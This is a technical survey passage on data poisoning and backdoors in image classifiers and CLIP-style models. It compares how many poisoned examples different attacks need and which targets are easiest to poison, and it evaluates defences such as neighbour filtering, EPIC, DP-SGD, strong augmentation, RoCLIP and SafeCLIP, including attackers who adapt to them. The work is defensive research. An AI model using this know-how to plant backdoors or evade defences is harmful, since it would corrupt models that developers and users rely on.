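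Zhu and colleagues used the same network and training procedure for each attack, so their results allow a fairer comparison. On CIFAR-10, the steganographic attack needed 432 poisoned images to reach about the same success rate as the patch did with 108, but the attacks ranked differently on another dataset.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Small patch | Blended picture | Steganographic noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
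| CIFAR-100 | 198 (0.396%) | 36.7% | 60.0% | 7.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 495 (0.99%) | 64.8% | 81.5% | 43.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 199 (0.199%) | 4.9% | 66.7% | 34.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 398 (0.398%) | 37.2% | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 995 (0.995%) | 60.5% | 90.0% | 85.7% |

On TinyImageNet, the steganographic attack beat the patch at every poisoning fraction and reached 60% with fewer than half as many poisoned images. A steganographic trigger therefore doesn't always need a higher poisoning fraction than a shared one. Image size may explain the reversal. TinyImageNet images have four times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images, and noise that covers the whole image grows with it, whereas a patch may not. The blended picture, a shared trigger that also covers the whole image, also did much better than the patch on TinyImageNet.

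Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack, which also uses a per-input trigger, needed no more poisoned images than a patch. It succeeded 99.1% of the time when Xie and colleagues poisoned 0.3% of the training images.

*BackdoorBench* classes the input-aware attack's triggers as visible and confined to part of the image, and steganographic triggers as invisible and spread over all of it. The input-aware triggers are also easy for a network to recognise, because the attacker trains their generator along with a classifier. The input-aware attack did not need more poisoned images than the patch, which suggests that variation alone does not raise the number needed. The faintness of the steganographic triggers may be a bigger obstacle.

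However, the triggers in this test may have had a lot in common. The original attack relied on training images with mismatched triggers to make each trigger fail on other images. Xie and colleagues list no such images for this attack, although they list similar ones for another.

Their results with Neural Cleanse also suggest shared features. The defence finds one pattern that works as a trigger on all images, adds it to clean images with correct labels, and briefly retrains the network on them. This cut the success rate to 6.7% for the input-aware attack and 1.7% for the steganographic attack, but left it at 90.5% for the blended attack. Although Neural Cleanse had failed in the tests by Li and colleagues, in these CIFAR-10 networks one pattern seems to have been similar enough to the input-aware and steganographic triggers for the retraining to remove them.

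Other attacks that change each input differently used far more poisoned data. For WaNet, which warps each image slightly, Xie and colleagues poisoned 5% of the images (at most 2,500) and warped another 10% without changing their labels. For BPP, which reduces the number of colours, they poisoned 20% (at most 10,000). They took these settings from the original attacks and did not look for the smallest number of poisoned images that would work.

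An experiment by Carlini and Terzis separates the effect of variation from that of faintness more cleanly, although it doesn't use per-input triggers. They put the same patch either in the upper left corner of every poisoned picture or in a random position in each. With 75 poisoned examples, the fixed patch raised the similarity between triggered pictures by 2.5 standard deviations, while the randomly placed one had almost no effect. The patch was equally visible in both cases, so variation by itself can raise the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs.

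Placing the patch at random became the stronger attack above about 300 poisoned examples. Varying the patch's position made the trigger harder to learn from few examples, but with enough of them the network learned to recognise the patch wherever it appeared.

### How faintness and variation combine

A small change extends the shared-trigger calculation to triggers that vary between images. This version is also an illustration, not a published result. Let the features of poisoned image $i$ be $u_i+a\,v_i$, where $v_i$ is that image's own trigger direction and the trigger directions of any two images have a cosine of $r$. The assumptions about the contents $u_i$ and the strength $a$ are the same as before.

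If training again has to change the score of every poisoned image by $c$, the score of a new image with its own trigger changes by

$$c\cdot\frac{m\,a^2 r}{1+a^2(1-r)+m\,a^2 r},$$

where $m$ is the number of poisoned images. The part of a trigger that the others lack contributes $a^2(1-r)$. It works like extra content, because it helps the network fit that one image and no other. Only the common part, $a^2r$, adds up over all $m$ images.

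If $r=1$, all the triggers are the same and the formula reduces to the earlier one. If $r=0$, a new trigger has no effect, however many images the attacker poisons. With a faint trigger of strength 0.3 and a cosine of 0.1, the share is 45% for 100 poisoned images and 89% for 1,000. A shared trigger of the same strength reaches 90% with 100 poisoned images, so the varying trigger needs about ten times as many.

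The next table shows how many poisoned images it takes to change the label of a new image with a clean score of +4, when $c$ is −6.

| Strength of the trigger | Identical triggers ($r=1$) | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 23 | 47 | 241 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 14 | 74 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 39 |

For faint triggers, the number of poisoned images needed is roughly proportional to $1/(a^2r)$, so halving a trigger's strength raises it about as much as cutting the cosine to a quarter of its value. A strong trigger that varies a lot can therefore need fewer images than a faint one that varies less. The table gives 39 images for a strength of 1 and a cosine of 0.1, and 47 for a strength of 0.3 and a cosine of 0.5.

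This would account for both per-input attacks on CIFAR-10. Both triggers vary from input to input, but the input-aware trigger may produce a strong signal in the network, while the steganographic noise produces a weak one. How faint a trigger looks to a person is a poor guide to the strength of its signal, since a network can respond strongly to a pattern that people hardly notice.

The illustration leaves out clean data and keeps the features fixed. A network that trains all its layers can learn to give different patterns similar features, which raises $r$ during training and reduces the number of poisoned examples needed. The formula also implies that a trigger made for one image works equally well on any other. That matches Li and colleagues' results on their face network, where swapped triggers almost always worked, but not on their ImageNet network, where swapped triggers usually failed.

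### When one example is enough

At the other extreme, a single large poisoned example can plant a backdoor in the linear models mentioned earlier. Earlier proofs for a single example assumed that the attacker knows all the training data. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample*, show that the attacker only needs to know the size of the training set and to estimate the average and spread of the clean data's total length in one direction.

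Their simplest case is a linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a label. Suppose that clean data have no component in the attacker's direction, and that the poisoned example has length $\eta$ and the label 1. The trained model's output for that example is at least $1-\varphi$ if

$$\eta>\sqrt{\frac{1-\varphi}{\varphi\,C}},$$

where $C$ sets how much weight training gives to fitting the data compared with keeping the model's weights small. If $C=1$, an example of length 3 is enough for an output of 0.9.

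The trigger is a multiple of the poisoned example. In the proof for regression, the attacker chooses this multiple based on the model's output for the input, so that with the trigger the model outputs exactly the number the attacker wants. The attacker needs only one poisoned example because the trigger can be as large as necessary.

Peinemann and colleagues tested the attack on two regression tasks and two classification tasks, using the direction in which the data varied least. For spam detection, the backdoor worked on every triggered test email, and ordinary accuracy fell from 82.9% to 81.8%. For phishing website detection, it also worked every time, and accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points.

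The trigger sometimes worked without any poisoning. Classifiers trained on clean spam data gave the attacker's label to an average of 18.3% of triggered emails over five runs. The large spread between runs implies that the trigger worked on about 92% of emails in one run and on none in the other four. Since a trigger of this size can change a clean model's prediction, the poisoned example's effect is only the increase in the trigger's success rate over that of a clean model.

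The limited range of pixel values rules out very large triggers in photographs. But Peinemann and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which one poisoned document planted a backdoor in a document retrieval system, with success rates between 28% and 100%.

### Why counts from different studies rarely match

Attackers who can't choose labels usually need more poisoned examples for a backdoor. If a poisoned picture of a ship is correctly labeled "ship", the network can fit it from the ship alone and is less likely to learn the trigger. In Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the clean-label attack had the lowest success rate at 432 images. Clean labels also limit the number of poisoned examples, since the attacker can poison only images from one class. On CIFAR-100, their largest clean-label attack altered 495 of the 500 images in the class and succeeded only 44% of the time.

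A different design can offset this disadvantage. Xie and colleagues also ran a clean-label attack that slightly distorts the poisoned images and puts a patch in each corner. It succeeded 99.9% of the time with at most 150 poisoned images, as few as they used for the dirty-label patch.

The choice of patch can matter more than the number of poisoned images. Schwarzschild and colleagues swapped the patches of two clean-label backdoor attacks and left everything else the same. One attack's success rate fell by 8 percentage points, and the other's fell by 84 points, to 2%.

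The developer's choices also affect how many poisoned examples an attack needs. *BackdoorBench* compared networks with 1% of the training images poisoned, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10. Attacks with per-input triggers, including the steganographic one, generally did worse on VGG-19 than on networks with shortcut connections between layers, while the patch did particularly well on VGG-19. Data augmentation can also interfere with a small patch, because random cropping may cut it out of the picture. *BackdoorBench* suggests that this may be why networks sometimes fit the patched training images slowly.

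Results can differ as much between laboratories as between attacks. Xie and colleagues report a 100% success rate for a patch on CIFAR-10 with 0.3% of the images poisoned. Zhu and colleagues report 62.6% with 0.216% poisoned and 81.7% with 0.432%, so their rate at 0.3% would probably have been around 70%. The two groups used different networks and training settings. Comparing the patch's count from one study with the steganographic attack's count from the other could greatly exaggerate the gap between the two attacks.

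Attackers can also choose which images to poison. Zhu and colleagues trained a stand-in network on poisoned data and repeatedly switched to poisoning the images that were hardest for it to learn with the trigger. With 108 poisoned images, this raised the success rate from 0.9% to 36.6% for the patch attack that shifts every class to the next one, but only from 2.1% to 2.3% for the steganographic attack.

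Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency*, note that earlier methods of choosing which images to poison needed 47% to 75% as many images as random selection for the same success rate. But these methods rely on a trial attack, and their advantage can shrink if the developer's augmentation or training settings differ from those in the trial. The researchers also compared ways of choosing 500 CIFAR-10 images (1% of the training set). Poisoning the 500 images whose features the trigger changed least worked better than poisoning the 500 it changed most, but random selection beat both. The 500 least-changed images were probably too alike, because a random choice from the 5,000 least-changed images beat a random choice from the whole dataset. *BackdoorBench* tried simpler criteria, such as how confident a clean network was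 about each image, and found that random selection was best in most cases.

Using more poisoned examples can hurt the attacker by making them easier for a defence to detect. Anti-backdoor learning sets aside images that the network learns unusually quickly and later trains the network to forget them. In one *BackdoorBench* test of a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, the defence set aside 500 images. When the attacker had altered 2,500 images (5%), none of those 500 was poisoned, but when the attacker had altered 5,000 (10%), all of them were.

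In targeted poisoning, too, the same method can need very different numbers of poisoned examples. Shafahi and colleagues used feature collision to attack a frozen network that told dogs from fish, and one poisoned image was always enough. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, using 2,500 images to train the final layer. When the attacker had the developer's exact network, the attack succeeded 23% of the time with 50 poisoned images (2% of the training set), 59% with 100 (4%) and 93% with 250 (10%).

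When the developer used a different network, the success rates for the same numbers of poisoned images were 7%, 5% and 17%. Poisoning five times as many images did little to make up for the attacker not knowing which network the developer would use.

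## Which inputs are easiest to poison

The success of a targeted attack depends on the target input as well as on the method and the number of poisoned examples. An average success rate is informative for a backdoor because the attacker can use it on many inputs. A targeted attacker wants one particular input misclassified, and an average over other targets may not predict whether the attack will work on that input.

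In *Not All Samples Are Equal* (2025), Xu and colleagues measured how much targets differ. Their 900 gradient-matching attacks on airplanes, described earlier, succeeded 78.94% of the time on average. The attack succeeded on all eight networks for 528 of the combinations of photograph and label (58.67%), but on at most three networks for 157 of them (17.44%).

Chance can't explain this spread. If every combination had a true success rate of 79%, only about 15% of them would succeed all eight times, and about 1% would succeed three times or fewer. The 372 combinations that failed at least once had an average success rate of about 49%.

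Averaging over random targets keeps the choice of classes from distorting comparisons between attacks. Many earlier experiments used a single pair of classes, such as airplanes that the attacker wanted classified as frogs. When Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated feature collision, it succeeded 80% of the time with that pair and 92% with random pairs. But the average still combines easy and hard targets into one number.

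### How often clean training gets the input right

Xu and colleagues expected inputs that are hard to classify to be easy to poison. In a linear classifier, one could measure the difficulty by the distance to the decision boundary. In a neural network that distance is less informative, so they instead check the network's answer after every pass through the clean data, and repeat the training from several random starts. Their measure, *ergodic prediction accuracy* (EPA), is the share of these checks in which the network gives the input its true label $y_t$:

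$$\mathrm{EPA}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(f_{m,n}(x_t)=y_t\big).$$

Here $M$ is the number of training runs, $N$ is the number of passes in each, and $f_{m,n}$ is the network after pass $n$ of run $m$. A made-up example with two runs of five passes shows what it adds to ordinary accuracy:

| | Answers in run 1 | Answers in run 2 | EPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog A | wrong, right, right, right, right | right, right, right, right, right | 9/10 = 0.9 |
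| Frog B | wrong, right, wrong, right, right | wrong, wrong, right, wrong, right | 5/10 = 0.5 |

Both finished networks classify both frogs correctly, but the EPA shows that the network's answer for frog B was much less stable.

Xu and colleagues took the 50 test images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest from each CIFAR-10 class, and attacked each image with each of the nine other labels as the target. With 500 poisoned images (1% of the training set), gradient matching succeeded on 47.28% of attempts against the high-EPA airplanes and 93.83% against the low-EPA ones. Among three individual cars, one with an EPA of 0.9988 got the attacker's label 22% of the time, compared with 90% for one with an EPA of 0.6775 and 99% for one with an EPA of 0.0275.

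Clean networks almost always misclassify the third car, so an attack on it could succeed without any poison. A clean network gives each image only one label, so this can happen for at most one of the nine attacks on that image. Such errors could explain up to 11 percentage points of the success rate on unstable airplanes, but the gap between the two groups is 47 points.

The tests on a frozen network avoid this problem because Xu and colleagues used only images that every clean network classified correctly at the end of training. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 49.8% of attempts against the most stable of these images and 94.7% against the least stable. Feature collision succeeded in 1.2% and 28.4%, respectively.

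### With fewer poisoned images

A large supply of poisoned images can hide differences in how easy targets are to poison. Images of dogs are easy targets, and nearly every attack on them worked with 500 poisoned images. Xu and colleagues then gave the attacker fewer images.

| Poisoned images | Most stable dogs | Least stable dogs | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%) | 96.3% | 98.8% | 2.5 |
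| 375 (0.75%) | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7 |
| 250 (0.5%) | 73.8% | 96.3% | 22.5 |
| 125 (0.25%) | 58.8% | 95.0% | 36.2 |
| 50 (0.1%) | 26.3% | 66.2% | 39.9 |

Adding poisoned images does not necessarily make up for a difficult target. In another test, with ten targets of each kind, 50 poisoned images (0.1%) gave a 70% success rate on the least stable targets. On the most stable targets, 2,500 images (5%) gave 72.5%, barely more than with 750. An attacker who can choose the target may therefore gain more by picking an easy one than by poisoning fifty times as much data.

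### Outliers and confident answers

Shafahi and colleagues had already found in 2018 that some targets are easier to poison than others. Their attack succeeded in 70% of 50 runs on the airplanes their network was least confident about, compared with 53% of 30 runs on random airplanes. The difference is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance, but it agrees with the much larger experiments by Xu and colleagues.

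Shafahi and colleagues expect outliers and inputs near the decision boundary to be easier to poison. An outlier has few training examples around it, so the boundary can move there without changing the labels of many other inputs. A target close to the boundary needs only a small change in the classifier. They point out that a smart attacker would choose such targets.

Xu and colleagues tested whether targets could be selected by the finished network's confidence, which takes much less computation than EPA. They used images of airplanes that the attacker wanted classified as birds. One group had an average EPA of 0.996 and a final confidence of 99.85%, and the attack succeeded 47% of the time. The other had an EPA of 0.925 and a higher confidence of 99.99%, yet the attack succeeded 91% of the time. High confidence is therefore no sign that an image is safe. The test does not show whether low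 confidence would help find easy targets, because the second group contained only images with a confidence above 98%.

The surrounding data also seem to affect how easily a group of inputs can be poisoned. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* reports attacks on clusters of points in simple two-dimensional data, using linear classifiers. The attacker had to get half of a cluster misclassified. In one dataset with two well-separated classes, this took poisoned examples equal to 5% to 36% of the clean training set, depending on the cluster. One cluster needed twice as many poisoned examples as another, even though both were about the same size and distance from the boundary, and the clean classifier got every point in both right.

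Across thousands of clusters, neither the clean classifier's accuracy on a cluster nor its loss there predicted how hard the cluster was to poison. The increase in loss on all the clean data needed to make the classifier get the cluster wrong was a better predictor. If a cluster lies near the boundary but has confidently classified points all around it, moving the boundary past it raises the loss on those points too, and training works against that increase. The same predictor worked on census data with 57 features. These classifiers were all linear, so the result doesn't contradict the one for EPA, but it gives a reason why a measure of the target alone might miss something.

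### Taking the attacker's label into account

An input has the same EPA whichever label the attacker wants, but some labels are much harder to obtain than others. For ships, the average success rate was 67% with the hardest label and 93% with the easiest. Xu and colleagues propose two measures that depend on the label the attacker wants.

The *poisoning distance* is the size of the smallest single training step that would give the target the attacker's label. It starts from the weights $\theta_c$ of a clean network and uses the gradient $g_t$ of the loss on the target with the attacker's label $y_p$:

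$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0:\ f_{\theta_c-\eta g_t}(x_t)=y_p\}.$$

In the two-class final layer from earlier, with features of length 1, a fixed $b$ and the standard logistic loss, a frog with a score of +4 needs a step of about 4.1 to become a "ship", and one with a score of +0.5 needs about 0.8. In a real network, a search tries larger and smaller steps to narrow down where the label changes. The search needs only the network's weights and the target, so someone who downloads a trained network can run it without seeing the training data.

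The other measure is a lower bound on the number of poisoned examples. It comes from Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, who asked how much poisoned data it takes to make training settle on one particular set of weights. Training can settle only where the gradients of the clean and poisoned examples cancel. Let $w$ be the final-layer weights the attacker wants, and $g$ the average gradient of the clean examples at that point. If $w\cdot g$ is positive, the clean data push those weights to shrink, and the poisoned examples have to push them to grow. However the attacker designs it, a poisoned example can push only up to a certain limit, which depends on the number of classes $c$. The ratio of poisoned to clean examples must therefore be at least

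$$\tau=\max\left\{\frac{w\cdot g}{W\big((c-1)/e\big)},\,0\right\},$$

where $W$ is Lambert's function, defined by $W(z)e^{W(z)}=z$. With ten classes the limit is about 1.1. If $w\cdot g$ is 0.0022, the bound is 0.2%, or 100 poisoned images for 50,000 clean ones.

Xu and colleagues calculate this bound for the weights reached by the single step in the poisoning distance. Unlike the distance, the bound accounts for the resistance of the clean data.

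| Measure | What it needs | Depends on the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodic prediction accuracy | The clean training data, several training runs and the target's true label | No |
| Poisoning distance | The weights of a clean network | Yes |
| Lower bound on the budget | The weights of a clean network and the clean training data | Yes |

The distance, the bound and EPA can all be computed without running an attack. For one image and all nine labels, the distance took 1.3 seconds to compute and the bound took about 30 seconds. EPA requires several full training runs, but the same runs can score every test image. If the true label is unknown, a variant of EPA counts how often the network predicts its most common label for the image instead of the true one.

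The bound works better as a score for ranking targets and labels than as a test of whether an attack will succeed. An attack with fewer poisoned examples than the bound may still succeed, because many other sets of weights also misclassify the target and the attacker may reach one of those with less poison. Exceeding the bound doesn't guarantee success either, since Lu and colleagues prove only that it is a necessary condition for neural networks.

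The distance and the bound usually rank labels correctly by how hard they are for the attacker to obtain. Xu and colleagues compared the hardest and easiest labels to obtain for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The average distance was larger for the harder label in eight classes, and so was the average bound. For horses, both averages were larger for the easier label. The distances also varied more between targets in the same class than between the two labels.

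### How far the predictions hold

The contrast between 47% and 94% comes from the two ends of the range, since 50 images are only 5% of the airplanes in the test set. When Xu and colleagues picked 200 airplanes at random, the correlation between EPA and the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, so EPA would linearly explain about 2% of the variation in success. The correlation is about twice its standard error, which makes it barely distinguishable from zero. EPA can find groups of very easy and fairly hard targets, but it can hardly predict the result for an ordinary one.

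For Bullseye Polytope, the correlation was −0.511, which accounts for about 26% of the variation. A measure that doesn't depend on the attack can therefore be much more useful for one attack than for another.

EPA also worked with a different network, VGG-13, on CIFAR-10. With "bird" as the attacker's label, gradient matching succeeded on 22% of attempts against the most stable targets and all attempts against the least stable. The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, where Xu and colleagues tested two attacks, each with two attacker's labels, using 50 poisoned images (0.05%). The least stable targets were the hardest to poison in three of the four cases. With "1" as the attacker's label, gradient matching succeeded on 66% of attempts against the most stable targets and 25% against the least stable.

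They blame the small number of training images, 500 per class, which makes the network's predictions noisy during training. The number of classes may also matter. With 200 classes, the prediction for an unstable image can change among many wrong labels, and the attack succeeds only if the final prediction is one particular label.

### Which targets to report

Xu and colleagues recommend that researchers report an attack's success on the hardest targets, those with the highest EPA, instead of the average over random targets. They call this the worst case, meaning worst for the attacker. An attack that works on hard targets can succeed on almost any target, whereas a high average may come mostly from easy ones.

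A defense against poisoning should be judged by how well it protects the input that is easiest to poison. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) make the same argument in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* about a different attack, which is used to infer whether a particular example was in a model's training set. With false alarms on 0.1% of the examples outside the training set, the attack identified CIFAR-10 training images 4% of the time on average, but it identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. They point out that a developer could improve the average by adding examples that are already safe, without protecting the exposed ones.

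The most vulnerable images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land, and Feldman's memorisation score is also high for such images. A defence against poisoning could also halve the average success rate by protecting stable targets while the attack still worked on every unstable one. Xu and colleagues accept this, and advise defenders to protect the inputs with the lowest EPA first, for example by having a person check them. They acknowledge that attackers could use the same scores to find easy targets, but consider the added risk small because attackers can already do so by trying many attacks.

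The relevant success rate depends on whether the attacker can choose the target. An attacker who wants to get any one of a thousand banned pictures past a filter will pick the easiest, so the filter's owner needs to know the success rate on that picture. A contractor who wants to block a rival's bid has only one possible target. The success rate on the hardest targets would show whether the attack is likely to work even if that bid is a hard one.

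Identifying the most and least vulnerable targets takes more runs than measuring an average. A target with a true success rate of 80% has a 17% chance of succeeding eight times out of eight, so some of the 528 combinations with a perfect record were probably less vulnerable than they looked. Aerni and colleagues needed 20,000 trained networks to measure the exposure of individual images precisely. They then got close to the result for the most exposed image with only 64 networks by adding 500 deliberately mislabelled images and measuring the attack on those. Researchers who test poisoning can avoid part of the problem by using EPA to choose hard and easy targets before running any attacks, so that lucky runs don't affect which targets they classify as easy.

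## Detection, prevention and provable limits

Targeted poisoning is hard to detect. The target input usually isn't in the test set, and even if it is, a successful attack lowers measured accuracy on 10,000 images by only 0.01 percentage points. The attack uses no trigger and leaves the target image unaltered, so methods that reconstruct triggers or detect triggered images don't work. The developer also doesn't know which input the attacker has chosen. Most defences therefore look for the poisoned training examples, or limit how much a few examples can change the model.

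### Examples whose neighbours have other labels

A poisoned image made by feature collision might carry the label "dog" but have the features of a fish, so most of the training images nearest to it in feature space are fish. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) use this mismatch to filter training data in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. For each training example, their filter finds the $k$ examples with the most similar features and removes the example if its own label is not the most common among those $k$.

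If $k$ is too small, poisoned images that lie close together can outvote the clean images around them. Setting $k$ to more than twice the number of poisoned images prevents this, but the developer doesn't know how many there are. Peri and colleagues recommend a $k$ between one and two times the number of examples in a class. Much larger values remove too many clean images.

In its first test, the neighbour filter faced 16 successful attacks, each with 50 poisoned images that contained a faint copy of the target. It removed 799 of the 800 poisoned images and 0.6% of the clean ones, and every attack then failed. A simpler filter, which discards the images furthest from the centre of their class, found only 395 of the poisoned images. Against 102 successful Convex Polytope attacks with five poisoned images each, the neighbour filter removed all 510 poisoned images and 4.3% of the clean ones.

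These tests favored the filter in two ways. Peri and colleagues computed the features with networks trained on clean data, which a developer may not have. Both attacks also place poisoned images near the target's class, and Peri and colleagues warn that the filter may fail against attacks that don't. Gradient matching doesn't, and *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) reports that the filter only reduced that attack's success rate from 25% to 21% on networks trained from scratch.

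### Examples with isolated gradients

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman found that most poisoned images contribute nothing to such an attack. Of 500 images made by gradient matching, about 8% (40 images) were enough for the attack to succeed, and it failed without them. They argue that few images can match the target's gradient within the pixel limit because the gradient has so many dimensions. The images that do match it start from different points and approach it from different directions, so early in training their gradients stop resembling those of their own class and don't resemble one another.

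Their defence, EPIC, drops these isolated examples. After some ordinary training, it picks representative examples from each class, between 10% and 30% of the data in total, and assigns every example to the representative with the most similar gradient. It then drops each representative with no other example assigned to it, and repeats the process every few passes.

The table compares EPIC with other defences against gradient matching. The attacker poisoned 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images (1%), changing pixels by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and the networks trained for 40 passes. The adversarial poisoning defence creates its own poisoned images during training so that the network learns to withstand them. DP-SGD limits the size of each example's gradient.

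| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 92.5% | 15 minutes |
| Neighbour filter | 21% | 91.9% | 145 minutes |
| DP-SGD | 2% | 70.3% | 16 minutes |
| Adversarial poisoning, medium setting | 1% | 90.7% | 122 minutes |
| EPIC, 10% representatives | 2.7% | 90.9% | 22 minutes |
| EPIC, 30% representatives | 1.0% | 87.0% | 17 minutes |

After 200 passes over the training data, gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time without a defence. EPIC with 10% representatives reduced the success rate to 2.3% and lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. When only the final layer was trained, EPIC cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 86% to 1% with no loss of accuracy.

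The accuracy lost in training from scratch may come from rare clean images. A correctly labelled picture of an unusual bird can also have an isolated gradient, and Feldman's work suggests that networks need to memorise some such pictures.

An attacker who knows about EPIC would try to make poisoned images whose gradients form a cluster. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman argue that keeping the gradients similar throughout training would take too much computation, and that starting from similar images is not enough. They leave open whether an attacker could succeed by optimising which images to start from.

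### Mixed images and limited gradients

A network often has to bend its decision boundary around a small region to give one target the wrong label. In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020), Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues tried to prevent this with strong data augmentation. One method, mixup, trains the network on weighted averages of two images, with their labels averaged in the same proportions. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. MaxUp makes several altered versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

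Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, limited the effect of each example directly. They used DP-SGD, a training method designed to protect the privacy of training data. It replaces the gradient $g_i$ of each example by

$$g_i\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right),$$

so that no gradient is longer than $C$, and then adds random noise. Poisoned examples tend to have unusually large gradients. In one attack on a model that classified shopping records, the poisoned gradient was on average 7.5 times as long as the clean ones with ordinary training, and 1.1 times as long with DP-SGD.

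On the shopping records, a limit of $C=0.1$ cut the success rate of attacks with a single poisoned example from 47% to 9%. For an image network trained on CIFAR-10, the same limit cut the success rate from 50% to 21% but reduced accuracy more. The loss of accuracy was 0.48 on the researchers' scale, and they were looking for settings with a loss below 0.1. Adding noise gave about the same protection with a loss of 0.15.

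Several poisoned examples can overcome the limit because their gradients add up. On the shopping records, attackers who could use more than one example succeeded at least 94% of the time at every limit tested, although the average number they needed rose from 1.1 to 5.4. Adding enough noise reduced the success rate to 7%, but the loss of accuracy was then 0.75.

Borgnia and colleagues also tested both kinds of defence against attackers who knew about them and designed their poisoned images on a network trained with the same defence. The attackers used gradient matching on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images (1%) and pixel changes of up to 16.

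| Defence | Success, ordinary attacker | Success, attacker who knows the defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts and mirroring only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |
| DP-SGD, stronger noise | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

When the attacker knew the defence, attacks still succeeded at least 60% of the time against every method that kept accuracy within one point of the undefended network's. MaxUp was the most effective defence, but it lowered accuracy by six points. Attackers who knew about CutMix appeared to succeed 15 percentage points less often than those who didn't, but the results are averages over only 20 runs, so this difference is about one standard error.

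The ranking changed for a backdoor with a small patch. When the attacker put the patch on every training image of one class, mixup left the attack's success rate at 100%, while CutMix reduced it to 36%, probably because CutMix's pasted rectangles often cut the patch apart.

### Image-text models

CLIP-style networks need a different kind of filter because a poisoned example can be an ordinary photograph with an ordinary caption that describes something else. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduces RoCLIP, a defence that periodically ignores the original captions. In every third pass through the data, it pairs each image with the caption most similar to that image in a large random pool. A picture of a deer with a caption about trucks will then probably get a different caption, because early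 in training the network doesn't yet associate that picture with trucks. RoCLIP also augments both images and captions.

RoCLIP was tested on networks trained on a million image-caption pairs. The attacks targeted 16 images, using 50 poisoned pairs for each (800 in total, or 0.08%). Without a defence, 15 of the 16 attacks succeeded (93.75%), and with RoCLIP two did (12.5%). A smaller experiment suggests that much of this protection comes from augmentation. On its own, augmentation reduced the success rate from 75% to 12.5%, and the caption pool reduced it to zero. Augmentation also accounted for the improvement in accuracy reported for RoCLIP, since the pool alone slightly lowered accuracy.

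In *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2024), the same researchers later found larger weaknesses in RoCLIP. When they used the pool in every second pass to resist more poison, average accuracy fell by 8 to 10 percentage points. On the Visual Genome dataset, 37.5% of the attacks still succeeded.

Their newer defence, SafeCLIP, tries to keep poisoned pairs out of the matching step altogether:

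1. For five passes, the network learns from images and captions separately, so that pictures of deer group together and so do captions about trucks.
2. For one pass, it learns to match images with their captions, but at about a hundredth of the usual learning rate.
3. SafeCLIP puts the pairs that now match best into a "safe" set and trains the network to match only those. It keeps learning from the other images and captions separately, and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the data after each pass.

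When 500 of a million pairs (0.05%) were poisoned, SafeCLIP's first safe set contained 11% of the data, and only 0.0004% of that set was poisoned. None of the 16 targeted attacks succeeded on any of the four datasets, and average accuracy was about the same as without a defence. However, zero successes in 16 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 17%. One attack in 16 succeeded when 0.1% of the pairs (1,000) were poisoned, and at 0.5% SafeCLIP could no longer separate most of the poisoned pairs.

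The researchers considered two attacks designed to get around SafeCLIP. They tested one, a backdoor that exploits SafeCLIP's separate learning from images, and it failed. They dismissed the other, which uses blends of two images, arguing that it is a weaker version of attacks they had already tested.

### Tracing a wrong answer

If the customer in the spam example discovers that the filter blocked the rival's bid, they will want to know why. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes a method for tracing such a prediction to the training examples behind it. An attacker with only a few poisoned examples needs each one to strongly influence the target, whereas an ordinary prediction depends weakly on many examples. The method therefore flags inputs with an unusual number of highly influential training examples.

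An earlier method, TracIn, estimates the influence of a training example $z_i$ on a prediction $z$ from weights $\theta_t$ saved at several stages of training:

$$\sum_t \alpha_t\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z_i;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta\ell(z;\theta_t),$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the size of the training step. Once the network has fitted an example, the example's gradient becomes small, and so does its estimated influence. Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated the problem with a network that learned to separate frogs from a class containing airplanes and 150 handwritten zeros. For new images of zeros, the existing methods consistently failed to rank those 150 examples as highly influential.

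The solution is to divide each gradient by its length so that only its direction matters, which improved the ranking score by up to 25 times. A gradient-matching attacker aligns the direction of the poisoned images' gradients with that of the target's, so the closer the match, the easier the poisoned images should be to detect with this method.

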